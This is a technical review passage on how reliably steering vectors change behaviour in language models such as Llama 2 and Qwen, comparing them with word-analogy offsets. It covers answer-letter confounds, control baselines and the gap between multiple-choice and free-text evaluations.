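An average can be computed even when the pairs disagree, so Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured the agreement directly in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. For each set, they computed a vector from 250 pairs, added it to Llama 2 7B's activations on 500 other questions, and measured how much it changed the score of the wanted answer letter relative to the unwanted one. The average change was in the right direction, but the change was in the wrong direction for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50%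 depending on the behaviour.

To measure agreement, they took the cosine between each pair's difference and the average vector s. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for behaviours with higher cosines. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, the differences were scattered, and some were at right angles to s.

As with word offsets, measuring each pair's cosine with the average makes the pairs look more alike than they are. When a typical pair's offset has a cosine of 0.5 with the average, the offsets of two typical pairs have a cosine of only about 0.25 with each other.

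Offsets aligned this loosely would usually fail the honest analogy test, but steering requires less alignment. Suppose the ideal change for a question is its own difference d. Adding the steering vector s then moves the hidden state in the right direction whenever the cosine between s and d is above zero, and any movement in that direction counts, even if the model still picks the same letter. This may be why vectors from loosely aligned pairs can work on average.

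Braun and colleagues also projected the positive and negative hidden states onto the line through the two group averages and divided the distance between the averages by the spread within the groups. If the averages are at 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio is 4. Behaviours with higher ratios were easier to steer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the size of the difference between positive and negative examples did not predict steering success across 50 behaviours. These findings are compatible, because a large difference between the averages doesn't separate the groups if the spread is just as large.

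Agreement between pairs doesn't guarantee that steering will work, though. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), compares seven ways of writing the training prompts. Some put an instruction before each question, encouraging the behaviour in the positive text and discouraging it in the negative text. With some of these prompts, the differences agreed so well that for most behaviours a vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with a vector from 500. Yet these vectors steered no better than the rest. The differences probably agree because every pair contains the same two instructions, so each difference includes the same shift between them, whether or not that shift affects the answers. Wrongly paired countries and capitals have fairly parallel offsets for a similar reason.

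Cosine similarities between vectors from different kinds of prompt ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but behaviours that were easy to steer with one kind were mostly easy to steer with the others. A behaviour may therefore have several usable directions instead of one characteristic offset.

A stable average is also weak evidence that the differences for individual pairs agree. With the standard prompts, Braun found that vectors averaged over 150 random pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500 pairs for most behaviours. But because the 150 pairs were among the 500, the cosine would be √(150/500), or about 0.55, even if all 500 differences were perpendicular and equally long.

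### When the vector follows the letter

In the multiple-choice format, the two texts in a pair differ in their final letter as well as in the behaviour. Let r be the part of the difference that comes from the behaviour and f the part that comes from ending on A instead of B. Let gᵢ be 1 if A is the positive answer to question i and −1 if B is. Then

dᵢ = r + gᵢ f, and s = r + (average gᵢ) × f

Word frequency enters an average word offset in the same way. Averaging cancels f if A and B are the positive answer equally often, but if the positive answer always has the same letter, f remains however many pairs are used.

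Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested vectors with fixed letters. They built them from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". Then they reassigned the letters and left the vectors alone. A vector that shifts answers from "taboo" to "expected" should ideally follow "expected" to its new letter. These are the average results for four models:

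| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

(The figures are changes in log-likelihood margins, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.)

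The vectors matched the answer letter more than the meaning every time. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect, but removing it didn't make the vectors match the meaning any better. The letter effect almost disappeared when Gao and colleagues took the hidden states from before the answer options appeared.

The pattern didn't hold for a different set of moral judgments, where the vectors followed the meaning. One of the four models, Qwen, also favoured the meaning on the social norms in a broader test that changed the symbols and the order of the options as well.

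Balancing the letters doesn't fully solve the problem. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) balanced 40 datasets so that each letter was the positive answer equally often, and likewise Yes and No where those were the answers. Many datasets were still much easier to steer towards one letter than the other, such as B for one test of corrigibility and A for a test of self-awareness. In several datasets, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on nearly half the questions.

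A good average can hide this. Suppose a vector raises the wanted answer's lead by 1 through its effect on the behaviour, and also raises A's score relative to B's by 1.5. The total effect is 2.5 when A is the wanted answer and −0.5 when B is. If each is the wanted answer equally often, the average is 1, but half the questions move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found two clusters of effects in some datasets. The letters and the choice between Yes and No explained much of the variation in some cases but left most of it unexplained in others.

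Balancing should have removed f from the average, so the formula above must be too simple. The behaviour part r may favour one letter, or the later layers may respond to r differently depending on the letter.

How well steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on the model, much as analogy accuracy depends heavily on the relation. Across datasets, steerability in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B correlated at 0.77. Steering vectors also carried over fairly well to prompts with added instructions, but somewhat less well when those instructions changed how the unsteered model behaved. This is a practical problem because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show.

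### What do steering vectors outperform?

Linzen's baselines showed how much of an analogy score remained without the offset. One of them, ONLY-B, ignores the example pair. Its closest equivalent in steering is the unsteered model, which steering studies routinely include. In the best setting Turner and colleagues tried, GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings in more than 90% of completions with a "weddings" vector and in about 2% without it.

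Instructing the model to show the behaviour is a stronger baseline. Panickssery and colleagues compared this with steering on Llama 2 13B, using multiple-choice questions. An instruction alone scored higher than the vector alone for three of the seven behaviours, including refusal (0.95 against 0.86), and the vector scored higher for the other four.

Linzen's IGNORE-A, which leaves out the subtracted word, corresponds to adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate". Turner and colleagues report that such one-sided vectors are less effective. In the one example they print, the model keeps insulting the reader.

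Outperforming the unsteered model shows only that a vector has some effect. To check whether any added vector would have a similar effect, Turner and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector. At that length, the random vectors had no visible effect on the text. At ten times that length, the strength used for steering towards anger, they changed the text noticeably but left it coherent. The anger vector changed the next-token probabilities less than a random vector of equal length did, which suggests that its effects are more targeted.

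A random vector is nearly at right angles to any direction that matters, so it is an easy baseline to beat. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) added harder baselines for a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. Some were random combinations of the eight directions in which the hidden states vary most. Others averaged the real differences after flipping the sign of each at random, so that chance decided which text counted as positive. They scaled all the vectors to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

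The real vector had an average effect of 4.23. Luo and colleagues compared it with 320 control vectors of each kind:

| Control vectors | Cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector | Effect at the 95th percentile | Larger effect than the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the top eight directions | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Signs flipped at random | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

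Under the strict criterion that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance, the real vector's average effect beat the first two kinds of control but not the vectors with flipped signs. This is weak evidence against the vector, because the four controls that did better all had cosines above 0.8 with it. The sign-flipping control is less informative the more closely the pairs agree. If all the differences were identical, flipping signs at random would nearly always leave a shorter vector pointing in the same or opposite direction, and adjusting its strength would make it a copy or mirror image of the real vector.

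Shuffling the pairs can't replace it, because shuffling doesn't change the average difference. A test like pairing consistency would have to compare the individual differences, and Braun and colleagues report no such comparison. That comparison would also be hard to interpret, because the two halves of a shuffled pair have different questions as well as different answers.

The average also didn't show that at least seven of the 128 test questions moved by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. The vector failed a separate criterion for the worst-affected questions against all three kinds of control. A steering vector can meet such criteria. One for continuing English text in French passed a similar set of tests, including the one for the worst cases, in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

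### Where the comparison with word analogies breaks down

Unlike the sum in a word analogy, the sum in a steered model passes through further layers, and multiple-choice steering with balanced letters couldn't work without them. Suppose that somebody adds s after the last layer. Leaving out normalisation, A's score relative to B's changes by

(e_A − e_B) · s

where e_A and e_B are the letters' rows in the unembedding. The change is the same for every question. If A is the wanted answer half the time, the effect is positive on half the questions and equally negative on the others, and the average is zero. A positive average is possible only if later layers combine the vector with the question, so that it favours whichever letter stands for the wanted behaviour. A reversal rate near 50%, the worst that Tan and Braun found, is what a plain preference for one letter would produce.

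The layers before the steering point also affect the result. Turner and colleagues took the difference between the token-table vectors for "Anger" and "Calm", which is the closest thing in GPT-2-XL to a word2vec offset, and added ten times that difference at layer 20. This made the text barely angrier, if at all. Adding ten times the difference between the two words' hidden states at layer 20 made it abusive. Differences from just before layer 2 had an intermediate effect. They conclude that much of the processing that turns the two words into a usable vector happens in the early layers. But they note that hidden states are much shorter in the earliest layers, so the length of the added vector could explain some of the gap.

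Whether a steering vector seems to work can also depend on how researchers test it. Gao and colleagues retested three of Panickssery and colleagues' vectors on Llama 2, using both multiple-choice questions and free text. The refusal vector greatly raised the score of the refusing answer in multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusal in free text. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but made the free-text replies more sycophantic. Only the hallucination vector had the intended effect in both tests.

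Panickssery and colleagues had reported that all seven of their vectors worked in free text, as rated by GPT-4. Gao and colleagues used three language models as raters, and the models' scores had a correlation of 0.93 with human scores on 180 replies, so a rating error is unlikely to explain their result for refusal.

Steering toward refusal also has no single correct hidden state as its target, because a model can refuse a request in many ways. In the word analogy, *queen* has its own vector, so a researcher can measure how close the sum comes to it. For refusal, researchers can check where whole groups of hidden states end up, but the averages prove nothing, because s is defined as the difference between the positive and negative averages. Adding s to every negative hidden state therefore moves that group's average exactly onto the positive average, whatever the two groups of texts are.
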